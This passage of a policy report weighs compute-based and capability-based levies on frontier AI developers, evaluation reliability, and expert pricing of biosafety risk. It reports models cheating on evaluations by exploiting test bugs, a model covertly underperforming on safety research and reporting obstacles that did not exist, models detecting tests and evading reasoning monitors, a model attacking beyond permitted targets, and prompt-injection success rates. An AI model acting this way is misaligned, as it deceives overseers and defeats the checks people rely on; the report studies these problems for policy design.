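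The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank, opposes a tax on compute in *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer*. It says some supporters want to slow job losses and other disruption, while others want a new source of revenue. It accepts that governments tax cigarettes to discourage smoking, but argues that computing is not a vice, since people use AI for medicine, translation and engineering. It also argues that it is too early to rewrite the tax code for a future nobody can foresee.

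The point about useful applications does apply to a levy on risk, because a charge per FLOP is the same whether the compute goes into a drug-discovery model or a system that can find security flaws. But most users of AI would not pay a levy on training, and most specialised models are small enough to owe very little. ITIF's warning about investment abroad also applies, and is more serious for a levy on risk than for a tax on revenue.

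### Two proposals aimed at risk

Sammet and Wale designed a "data tax" for a hackathon on slowing progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people across most kinds of work. They posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where AI risk is a common topic. In its simplest form, the tax is

parameters × bytes of training data × a rate

minus a fixed allowance that spares small models. Since training compute is roughly six times parameters times tokens, this is close to a levy on training compute under another name.

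Sammet and Wale choose the rate so that a model with 175 billion parameters, trained on 45 terabytes of text, would owe $1 billion, about 200 times what they think the training cost. At the same rate, a model that detects skin cancer from images, with 800,000 parameters and 7.2 gigabytes of data, would owe 73 cents. To enforce the tax, they suggest making operators keep their chips' usage logs for at least a year and treating removal of the logging function as serious tax evasion. A developer that trained an existing model further would pay only for the increase. Companies that had already trained large models would escape the tax on them and gain an advantage over newcomers.

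The blogger thezvi, in *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, makes a similar suggestion to tax training runs at a rate that rises with the size of the run. He was responding to a proposal to tax each request to a language model. He argues that a fixed charge per request would encourage developers to train the most powerful model they could, so that each request was worth the tax.

Both proposals assume that dearer compute makes the world safer. Jensen and colleagues test that assumption in a model of developers racing to build a new AI system. Each developer buys compute at the same price and divides it between performance and safety:

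performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

Safety here means the odds that a developer does not cause a disaster. A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. A and B are constants. The exponents α and β measure how quickly safety and performance rise with compute, and θ measures how much harder a system is to keep safe as it becomes more powerful. When developers are identical, a higher price for compute makes a safe outcome more likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

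Suppose α = β = 0.5, so the dividing line is θ = 1. Suppose also that each developer starts with a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster, and that a levy leads it to halve its compute for both performance and safety. If θ is 2, performance falls so far that the systems become easier to control despite less safety work, and the chance of disaster falls to 0.7 per cent. If θ is 0.5, the loss of safety work matters more, and the chance rises to 1.2 per cent.

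Jensen and colleagues think θ may be low where customers insist on safety, as with self-driving cars. People worried about AGI usually expect θ to be high, because a more capable system could do more damage and would be harder to supervise. There is far less research on how safety improves with compute than on how performance does, so the sign of the effect is uncertain. The model is also simple, with compute as the only input and a fixed set of developers.

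A levy that exempted safety work would avoid the problem in the model, but developers can use the same chips for safety work and other research, and would have a reason to label the other research as safety work. *Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026) proposes a tax credit for AI safety research, on the grounds that AI laboratories spend tens to hundreds of times more on making systems powerful than on making them safe. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel accept a version of the labelling problem in return for a policy that costs American companies less. Like the rebate for inspecting valves, the credit would reward only the safety work that officials could recognise.

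### How quickly the charge decays

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so a levy fixed in dollars per FLOP charges less for the same capability every year. Irwin and colleagues give the example of a company that halves the FLOP it needs to write the code for a website. Its FLOP tax also halves, though the code replaces just as much human work. A per-FLOP levy on risk would fall in the same way, even if the more efficient model was just as dangerous.

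How fast this happens is disputed. Anson Ho and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a nearly threefold gain in efficiency each year. Their range for the halving time was five to fourteen months, which means a yearly gain of between about fivefold and less than twofold. They measured performance by how well models predict text, and efficiency may rise faster or slower for the abilities that regulators worry about. The table shows how three possible rates would affect a levy that starts at $500 million.

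| Yearly gain in efficiency | Levy after one year at $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP | Levy after one year if it rises with the square of compute |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $167 million | $56 million |
| Sixfold | $83 million | $14 million |
| Sixteenfold | $31 million | $2 million |

*Charge for a model as capable as one that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year earlier. Both levies would have charged $500 million for the earlier model.*

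The last column is one version of the rising rate that thezvi prefers. It keeps the tax on small models low, but the tax on large ones falls much faster when methods improve. Sammet and Wale chose a proportional rate partly for this reason. Suppose officials set the tax on a model large enough to be AGI at $1 trillion, and someone then finds a way to build AGI with half as many parameters. A proportional tax would still be $500 billion, which nobody could pay. A tax that rose steeply enough might fall by a factor of a million. A rising rate also rewards developers for splitting their work. Replacing one run with two separate runs of half the size would cut the total bill from $500 million to $250 million under the squared levy, but leave it at $500 million under the proportional one.

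Officials could raise the rate each year to make up for better methods, but they would need to know how much the methods had improved. If they tripled the rate when efficiency had risen sixfold, the levy on the model in the table would be $250 million instead of $500 million. If they made the same mistake three years in a row, it would be about $63 million. To correct the rate, officials would have to measure what the models could do, and they might then consider charging for capability directly.

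A compute levy may also lose its effectiveness faster because of the incentives it creates. Faivre and Cen suggest that a tax on data centres' electricity or water could encourage companies to train and run their models more efficiently. That would serve the purpose of an electricity tax by reducing the load on the grid, but it could undermine a levy on catastrophic risk. A developer that owes $500 million a run has another reason to look for a training method that needs half the compute. If it finds one, it can build the same model for less, and so can anyone else who learns the method.

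### Does more compute mean more risk?

Compute can rank models in the wrong order even when they are about the same age. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, found that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its earlier GPT-4.5. If so, a levy based on training compute would have charged less for the newer and more capable model. Compute can still be useful despite one such error, just as the proxy in the four-firm example was useful despite firm C. But this error concerns a leading developer's main product, and a levy on frontier AI would cover few other products over which the error could average out.

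A levy on training compute alone misses the compute developers use to run a trained model, which is called inference. A model given more time to work through a problem, or many attempts at it, can solve problems it would otherwise get wrong. The levy therefore makes it relatively cheaper to train a smaller model and run it for longer. European banks responded similarly to levies on borrowing by taking more risk on their assets.

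Charging for inference too would remove that incentive, but most inference consists of ordinary requests. Raising the same $500 million from inference would mean taxing millions of people's requests for help with letters and homework in order to reach a few dangerous uses. The state would also have to detect models running on private computers. Irwin and colleagues recognise this problem for their token tax and suggest monitoring the chips, perhaps through an international register of advanced ones.

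Distillation creates another gap, because a developer can train a small model to imitate a large one and get much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute. The Commission's guidelines therefore also count the original model's compute, as Technology's Legal Edge reports. That works well enough for a threshold. Under a levy, though, a company that distilled its own model might have to pay twice for the same training, so officials would need to credit what it had already paid. A rival that distilled someone else's model may not know how much compute the original took.

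The guidelines are more lenient towards companies that modify a model. Mayer Brown reports that a company normally becomes responsible for the modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If a levy adopted this rule, four companies could each add 30 per cent in turn, together more than doubling the model's training compute, and none of them would owe anything.

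A commenter on Sammet and Wale's post raised a different objection. A thousand motorists do about a thousand times as much harm as one, so charging them all the same rate for fuel makes sense. But the first company to train a model at a new level of capability may create most of the danger, because it shows that the level is within reach and exposes the world to it for the first time. Once several companies have equally powerful models, another may add little danger. The commenter suggested charging developers only for models larger than a certain fraction of the size of the most advanced one, such as 30 per cent, and basing the charge on how far a model exceeds that threshold.

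If the charge were applied to compute and the leading model used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, developers would pay only for compute above 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, the leader would owe $350 million and a follower at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP would owe $50 million. The threshold would rise with the frontier, so small developers would stay exempt as the industry grew. But a developer's bill would also depend on its rivals. If another company trained a model with 10²⁷ FLOP, the charge on a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would fall from $350 million to $200 million, even though that run would be no safer.

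The objection is strong for dangers that arise when any developer first reaches a capability, such as losing control of a system more capable than any before it, but weaker for misuse. If ten companies have a model that can help design a biological weapon, terrorists have ten sets of safeguards to try, and the tenth company's may be the worst. Companies behind the leader also pressure it to hurry, as in Weil's example of Meta and OpenAI.

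If the first developer creates most of the danger, the decay of the levy matters less for followers. A follower that matches the leader a year later with a third of the compute pays a third of the levy, and may well add less than a third of the risk. But the leader is still undercharged. If efficiency triples in that year, the leader's next run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model that would have taken 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP the year before. The leader owes $500 million again, when it would have owed $1.5 billion for the same model a year earlier.

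### If developers train abroad

A levy that drives AI training abroad may not make the country that imposed it safer, because a pandemic started with the help of AI, or an AI system outside human control, could reach it from anywhere. The danger may increase if the developer moves to a country with weaker safety rules. By contrast, when a factory leaves town to avoid a tax on its smoke, the residents still get cleaner air.

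ITIF believes a compute tax in the United States would send investment elsewhere, and notes that companies already look for sites in Brazil, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. The National Law Review warns that AI companies may move their most compute-intensive work to countries with lower taxes unless governments coordinate. Irwin and colleagues cite research showing that innovative firms tend to move towards lower tax rates.

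A financial model of data centres from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives some reason to doubt that developers would leave quickly. Carnegie found that the time needed to connect a site to power matters most to companies choosing a location, and that energy costs and tax incentives are secondary. A developer would not give up a site that is ready now for one that would be ready in three years with a slightly lower tax bill. But at $2 per chip-hour, a levy of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP would add about 70 per cent to the cost of training compute. That may be enough to change these priorities, especially for a company that can rent capacity abroad without building anything.

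Governments can act against developers that move abroad. President Trump has threatened American companies with "a tremendous tax" if they build AI data centres in other countries, though Mint reports that he gave no details and had not discussed the idea with his officials. His administration has also introduced rules to restrict remote access to advanced American chips. Both measures have aims other than a levy on risk, but they suggest that a government could stop developers from avoiding such a levy by moving their servers.

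The state could also charge the levy when a developer first offers a model in its territory, wherever the training took place. The AI Act's duties work this way, and so would the token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose, which applies where the customer is. A company that wanted American or European customers could not then avoid the levy by training elsewhere. But the levy would be due only after training, and would not cover models the company kept for internal use. Other countries may also retaliate. Irwin and colleagues note that the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed digital services, most of which American companies provided.

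### A brake that works imperfectly

Supporters of a levy can accept most of these faults and reply that it only has to slow developers down. thezvi argues that training runs are much easier to find than everyday uses of AI, and that officials can ask whether the developer of any model in use paid the tax. He also expects developers to avoid the tax in ways that reduce the danger, mainly by training smaller models. That is plausible if smaller models are less capable, but not if developers have found a more efficient method.

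A rough calculation shows how much the levy might slow a developer down. Suppose the developer has a fixed training budget and compute costs $1.40 per 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is about what $2 per chip-hour implies. A levy of $1 per 10¹⁸ FLOP raises the cost to $2.40, so the budget buys about 42 per cent less compute. If better methods make compute go three times as far each year, the developer reaches each level of capability about six months later than it would without the levy. The delay is less than four months if efficiency rises sixfold a year, and a little over two months if it rises sixteenfold.

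A levy of $10 would delay the developer by about two years at threefold growth, but the developer would then owe $5 billion on the run that costs $700 million in compute, and it would save ten times as much by moving abroad or under-reporting as it would at the $1 rate. A developer that feared falling behind its rivals might also raise its budget instead of waiting. At the $1 rate, it could avoid the delay by spending about 70 per cent more.

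## Could AI developers be charged by what their models can do?

A compute levy charges less for an equally capable model as training methods improve. If the state instead based the levy on capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, developers with equally capable models would owe the same amount regardless of how much compute they had used. The levy would also cover all the capabilities a distilled model had learned from a larger one. Capability is also more directly linked to harm than compute is. A model cannot help someone break into a power company unless it is good at hacking, but developers may reach that skill level with very different amounts of compute.

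Unlike compute, capability has no natural unit. Evaluators measure it in several ways, and each would give a levy a different base.

### What the units mean

Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares it to IQ. For each benchmark, Epoch fits the equation

score = σ(α × (C − D))

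C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The constant α measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones, and σ is an S-shaped curve that turns the result into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. If α is 1, a model that scores 88 per cent is three units more capable than one that scores 27 per cent.

Those three units depend on the curve Epoch chose, and the zero point is a convention. Epoch first rated GPT-5 at 2.7 and now rates it at 150. At $1 million a point, the levy would have risen from $2.7 million to $150 million with no change in the model. Officials could adjust the rate for the new scale, but they would still have no reason to think that each point adds the same amount of danger. The index also doesn't closely track ordinary usefulness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real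 tasks from Epoch's office. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports its results in hours of human work. Its paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50 per cent time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. A model with a ten-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes people ten hours.

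An extra hour of time horizon does not always mean the same gain in ability, though hours sound easier to tax than index points. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis points out that if capability rose in proportion to the horizon, the step from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all previous progress in AI.

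METR's original chart showed the time horizon of the leading models doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, a levy per hour of time horizon would rise eightfold in a year, while a levy per doubling would rise by the same amount every four months. To choose between them, officials would need to know how fast the danger grows as the horizon lengthens.

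Tests of dangerous skills are a narrower base for a levy. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. It measures how often a model breaks into the network, how long that takes and what it costs. Evaluators can't test biological skills as directly, because a full trial would mean letting someone make a weapon.

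A levy based on a narrow set of capabilities gives developers a better way to reduce what they owe than one based on a general index. If the levy were based on skill in biology, a developer could lower its score by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, and still sell a good programming assistant. Under a general index, it could lower its score only by making the model worse at most things.

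Developers also assign risk levels to their own models. OpenAI rates each model's skills in three areas and adds safeguards at the High and Critical levels. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report on two models it released in November 2026. OpenAI rated both Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry, but only Astra High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. These levels come closest to describing what regulators fear. But they are categories, and OpenAI does not say how far apart they are. The company that assigns them would also be the one paying the levy.

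### One model, several bills

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that the model cheated more than any public model it had tested in the same way. On some tasks it exploited bugs in the test to reveal the hidden checks. On another it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated the horizon with them excluded and with them counted as successes.

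| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval | Levy at $1 million an hour | Levy at $10 million per doubling above one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | $11.3 million | $35 million |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | $71 million | $61 million |
| Success | over 270 hours | – | over $270 million | over $81 million |

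*Two possible levies on GPT-5.6 Sol. The horizons are METR's.*

METR considers none of these horizons a robust measurement. Charging per doubling of the horizon narrows the gap between the highest and lowest bill from about 24-fold to a little over twofold, but only because every increase in the horizon, including a real one, has less effect on the bill.

METR's usual rule works for measuring what a model can do within the rules, but it suits a levy on danger less well. A regulator would worry about a model that can find a hole in the test software and extract hidden information from it. Under the usual rule, a model that does this gets a lower score and so would pay a smaller levy.

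The discount would also vary between developers. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that, on a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cheated 11 per cent of the time and xAI's Grok 78 per cent. The security company Gray Swan tested for similar behaviour and found 4.1 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 (Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*). xAI's model cheated more in both tests, but the correction for cheating would differ a lot depending on which test it was based on.

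Scores also depend on the harness, the software that gives a model its tasks and manages what it remembers between steps. ARC Prize, a nonprofit, runs ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. Its paper *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with one that uses memory features designed by OpenAI. At $1 million per percentage point, the levy would be $62.7 million or $99.9 million. The score also depended on how much reasoning the tester allowed, ranging from 17.5 to 62.7 per cent with the standard harness.

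OpenAI had complained before about the standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent when the company changed both settings.

ARC Prize has good reason to keep both harnesses, because the standard one compares developers on equal terms and the other comes closer to what customers can do with the model. A levy on danger should probably use the second, because a criminal would use the best tools available, but officials would then depend on software from the company they were charging. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is worse. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes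 that news coverage, including its own, set Astra's 99.9 per cent against 7.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the lower figure came from the standard harness.

Newer work gives a clearer picture of the trend in capability than of any one model's level. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long people take to complete tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a plausible systematic error would raise or lower each horizon by a factor of 2.3. Even under METR's usual rule, the levy for GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore be anywhere from about $5 million to $26 million.

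In November 2026, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, models did worse on work that needed judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful.

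Tasks from real workplaces give much lower readings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of the company's own research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a 50 per cent horizon of perhaps two or three hours and a levy of $2 million or $3 million, even though the agents were newer than GPT-5.6 Sol. Success also varied by type of task, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and so greatly overstate what AI can do at OpenAI and Google. But hacking may be a tidy task too, because it is clear whether a break-in has worked, so the lower readings would not necessarily be the right basis for the levy.

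### Who gains from a low score?

Developers now want high scores because they use them to sell their models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it said the model led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 percentage points on a test of professional work. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* reports that the two models ran at different reasoning settings and Astra's score covered 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113.

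A levy would give developers a reason to want low scores as well. An evaluator finds out what a model can do by trying different prompts, tools and settings, so a developer could get a lower score without lying, by stopping early. AISI stresses that even its own results show only the minimum a model can do. At $1 million a point, the two settings that OpenAI found would have added $25 million to its levy, so it would have had little reason to look for them.

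Officials could respond by basing the levy on the highest score a developer advertises. That might work for programming, where customers want evidence of skill, but developers don't advertise how much their models know about making pathogens. Some developers would also stop publishing scores, so the public would know less about their models.

A model can also score below its ability without the developer intending it. thezvi's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI researchers who saw the model abandon working solutions and report obstacles that did not exist. The researchers then gave it matched coding tasks. Astra met about 10 per cent of the hidden marking criteria when the tasks were presented as safety research, and about 16 per cent when they were presented as work on making AI more capable. Telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half.

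A levy proportional to those scores would have been more than a third lower for the tasks described as safety research. In most of the sessions that first worried the researchers, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform, and automatic monitors did not flag the behaviour as misaligned. One researcher said they had no evidence the underperformance was strategic, and suggested that the model found the tasks suspicious but did not want to refuse openly. GPT-5.6 Sol did not show the same gap. The tasks did not test dangerous skills, so the experiment does not measure how far tests of those skills understate what models can do.

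Evaluators can look for deliberate underperformance. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system read the model's reasoning and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist of assurances. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 was unlikely to be holding back strategically. The method relies on honest answers from the developer and on reasoning that reflects what the model is doing. Both would be harder to count on under a levy, because the developer would gain from a low score. OpenAI also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests.

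Models also increasingly detect when someone is testing them. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cites. Hsu and Arnesen tested whether six models respect warnings, and compared the results with the models' behaviour in similar situations during real use. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of cases in the test, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent in real use.

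All six models did worse in the test than in real cases, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, whereas the usual worry is that models behave better when they know they are being watched. Success depended on what the model thought the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3 per cent of attempts when they guessed correctly, but in 22.8 per cent when they took it for a test of resisting malicious instructions. The test cases only roughly matched the real ones, and the test measured behaviour, not skill. Still, a regulator could not assume that recognising a test always pushes scores the same way, so it could not correct for this with a fixed adjustment.

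The problem extends beyond one company. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that Neo Research, a laboratory, found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could also tell when they were being evaluated. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had shown almost no such awareness a few months earlier. Under a levy based on official tests, a developer would pay less if its model did worse in those tests than in customers' use, much as European carmakers gained from the gap between laboratory and road results. The developer would therefore have less reason to find out why the model performed differently.

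### When models outgrow the test

AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt. GPT-6 Astra then succeeded in every run it finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Suppose a levy charged $1 million for each percentage point of success in finished runs. The charge would have been zero for Sol and $100 million for each version of Astra, although the later version was faster and cheaper. It would also be $100 million for every more capable successor. Officials would have learned from the levy that something had changed between Sol and Astra, but for most of the range of ability it would have given developers no reason to act differently.

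Some tests reach their limits before others. The programmer Simon Willison notes that GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on a hacking test called ExploitBench, up from 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only 42.4 per cent on another, ExploitGym, up from 30.3 per cent. METR's suite had a similar limit before its November update. The Decoder reports that only five of its 228 tasks were meant to take people 16 hours or more, so a few lucky or unlucky results could change a leading model's horizon a lot.

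Evaluators can write harder tests, but a new test has a new scale. To keep bills comparable, officials would have to run some models on both tests and work out how the scores correspond. That requires models with middling scores on both. If the old test gives only zeros and full marks, as Zero Energy nearly does for these three models, the scores can't be matched. Lewis raises a related problem with the general index. Benchmark designers aim their questions at the gap between what current models can do and what future models are expected to do, so an apparent acceleration may come partly from the new questions.

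### Paying for skill and getting no credit for care

Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure risk. OpenAI tested whether models given difficult or impossible tasks would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, did so in 48 per cent of cases, and the more capable GPT-6 Astra in none. A levy based on capability would charge more for Astra. OpenAI designed the test itself, and a model that recognises a test may behave better in it, but the result is a reason for regulators not to assume that a more capable model is more dangerous in every respect.

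Expected harm also depends on who can use a model, what it refuses to do and how well the developer guards it against theft. AISI tested the OpenAI models without the protections against cyberattacks that the public versions have. That is the right way to measure skill, but a charge based on the result would be the same whether the developer added them or not.

Suppose a model would cause $100 million of expected harm a year if its developer released it with no safeguards, and that $30 million of safeguards would prevent $80 million of that harm. Society would gain a net $50 million if the developer bought them. Under a flat capability charge of $100 million, the developer pays $100 million without safeguards and $130 million with them, so it has no financial reason to buy them. This is Shavell's result for precaution again, that a charge creates no incentive to take care if it doesn't depend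 on care. If the developer received an $80 million rebate for the safeguards, its total cost with them would fall to $50 million, so it would buy them.

The rebate has to match what the safeguards prevent, which also has to be measured. Gray Swan tests how often hostile instructions placed in a prompt can change a model's behaviour. Fakti.bg reports that such attacks succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3 per cent of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If officials scaled the $100 million charge by these rates, Google would pay $2.3 million and Nvidia $94.3 million.

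The test plainly separates the two models, but the rebate for Google would be far too large if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt has a 2.3 per cent chance of success and attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The success rate also does not reflect whether a developer spots the first few attempts and closes the account, which would give much better protection.

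Safeguards also change between versions of a model, so auditors would have to repeat their work for every release. OpenAI found that its November models had become easier to trick into answering high-risk requests, and it adjusted what they refuse before releasing them. A rebate based on the previous model's audit would have been wrong. Auditors would also have to limit each rebate to the danger that the safeguard addresses. Filters on a public service don't reduce the danger from thieves who copy the model, or from what the model does inside the developer's own laboratory. If half of the $100 million came from those two sources, even perfect filters should earn a rebate of no more than $50 million. As with the chemical plant's valves, a rebate for safeguards that auditors can check may also draw engineers away from safeguards that auditors can't check.

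### Would outside evaluators and penalties help?

Outside testers could choose the test settings and would not gain from a low score. The main weakness is that developers can set conditions on their access. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it also says the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

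METR later had much deeper access at Anthropic, where four of its researchers spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that such access still depends on company policy. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

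A levy would remove part of this difficulty. Tax authorities already see confidential accounts without publishing them, and a law could give evaluators the same right to inspect that bank examiners have. Faivre and Cen suggest using AI taxes to fund oversight, so developers would not choose and pay their own examiners. But evaluators with access may still be unsure what the evidence means. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain. A developer facing a bill of hundreds of millions of dollars would challenge it in court on the basis of that uncertainty.

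Penalties for understatement have to be large if officials seldom discover it. Suppose a developer reports a horizon of 11.3 hours when the right figure is 270. With a levy of $1 million an hour, it saves about $259 million. If the chance of discovery is one in five, the developer would have to lose about $1.3 billion when caught, or understating would still be profitable on average.

A penalty that size requires good evidence that the developer meant to mislead. The low ARC-AGI-3 scores for GPT-5.6 Sol came from an independent tester using its ordinary settings, and OpenAI wanted them higher. It would be fairer to charge the difference, with interest, whenever someone later gets a higher score from the same model under agreed conditions, and to reserve penalties for hiding test results or making false statements. That would remove most of the gain from stopping early, but it would not help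 with a skill that goes undiscovered until someone has used it.

### Exemptions and broad bands

A legislature could also exempt models that score below a set level. The test wouldn't have to be precise to exempt models far below that level, such as a small company's translation model. Lewis argues that benchmark scores are a reasonable guide to which of two models is better, even though they don't show by how much.

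Developers can exploit the exemption much more easily when a model is near the threshold. METR's interval for GPT-5.6 Sol under its usual rule runs from 5 to 40 hours, so whether the model qualified for an exemption below 12 hours would have depended largely on luck. If a model slightly above the threshold has a 40 per cent chance of scoring below it on any one test, a developer allowed to run three independent tests and submit the lowest score has a 78 per cent chance of being exempted. Officials could require developers to register every test in advance and use the average. An exemption for doing well on a safety benchmark is riskier, because it would excuse the most capable models based on behaviour that may change outside the test.

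Two or three broad bands would suit a ranking of models better than a charge per point or per hour, and OpenAI's High and Critical levels already work somewhat like this. OpenAI's declarations of which level a model has reached would need outside confirmation once money depended on them. A model in the middle of a band would owe the same under most reasonable choices of harness and scoring, though a developer near a boundary could still gain a lot from a slightly lower score. Officials who were sure that one model belonged in a higher band than another would still have to decide whether the higher model's developer should pay twice as much or a hundred times as much.

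## Can experts or insurers set the price?

To decide how much more a developer in a higher band should pay, officials need to put a dollar value on the danger. They could ask experts to estimate it, or make developers buy insurance and let insurers set the charge. Both ideas have been proposed in detail for research on dangerous viruses, where scientists have tried to calculate how many people an experiment can be expected to kill.

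### Two prices for one laboratory

In 2014 the US government paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and two coronaviruses deadlier or more contagious. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, supported the pause and estimated the danger from a single high-containment laboratory working on such a flu virus. They multiplied three things:

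- The chance that a worker catches the virus. American laboratories had reported 4 accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent a year.
- The chance that the infected worker starts a worldwide outbreak, which simple models put at 5 to 60 per cent.
- The number of deaths. Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population, and the altered virus might kill anywhere from 1 to 60 per cent of the people it infected.

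The first two steps put the laboratory's chance of causing a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 a year. The third puts the deaths from such a pandemic at 20 million to 1.6 billion, according to the corrected figures in *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015). The expected toll is therefore 2,000 to 1.6 million deaths per laboratory per year. At the $9 million per death that Viscusi and Zeckhauser use, the laboratory would owe between $18 billion and $14 trillion a year.

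Ron Fouchier ran one of these laboratories, at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he used the same infection records and concluded that his laboratory would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years. None of the four infections had involved a virus, so he began with an infection rate below 1 per 70,000 workers a year and reduced it for each of his laboratory's safeguards.

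| Reason for the reduction | Chance divided by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | Vaccine studies in healthy adults |
| Antiviral drugs after any exposure | 5 | Drug studies |
| Vaccinated and treated workers shed less virus | 100 | Assumption, drawing on drug and vaccine studies |
| Quarantine after any exposure | 100 | Assumed fall in contacts from about 100 to 1 or none |
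| The virus has adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | Assumption |

*Fouchier's reductions, rounded. The first three apply to the chance of infection and the others to the chance of spread.*

Fouchier's probability would give a charge of about $5,400 a year if an outbreak killed 20 million people, the lowest toll in Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation. The lowest charge from their figures is more than three million times as high.

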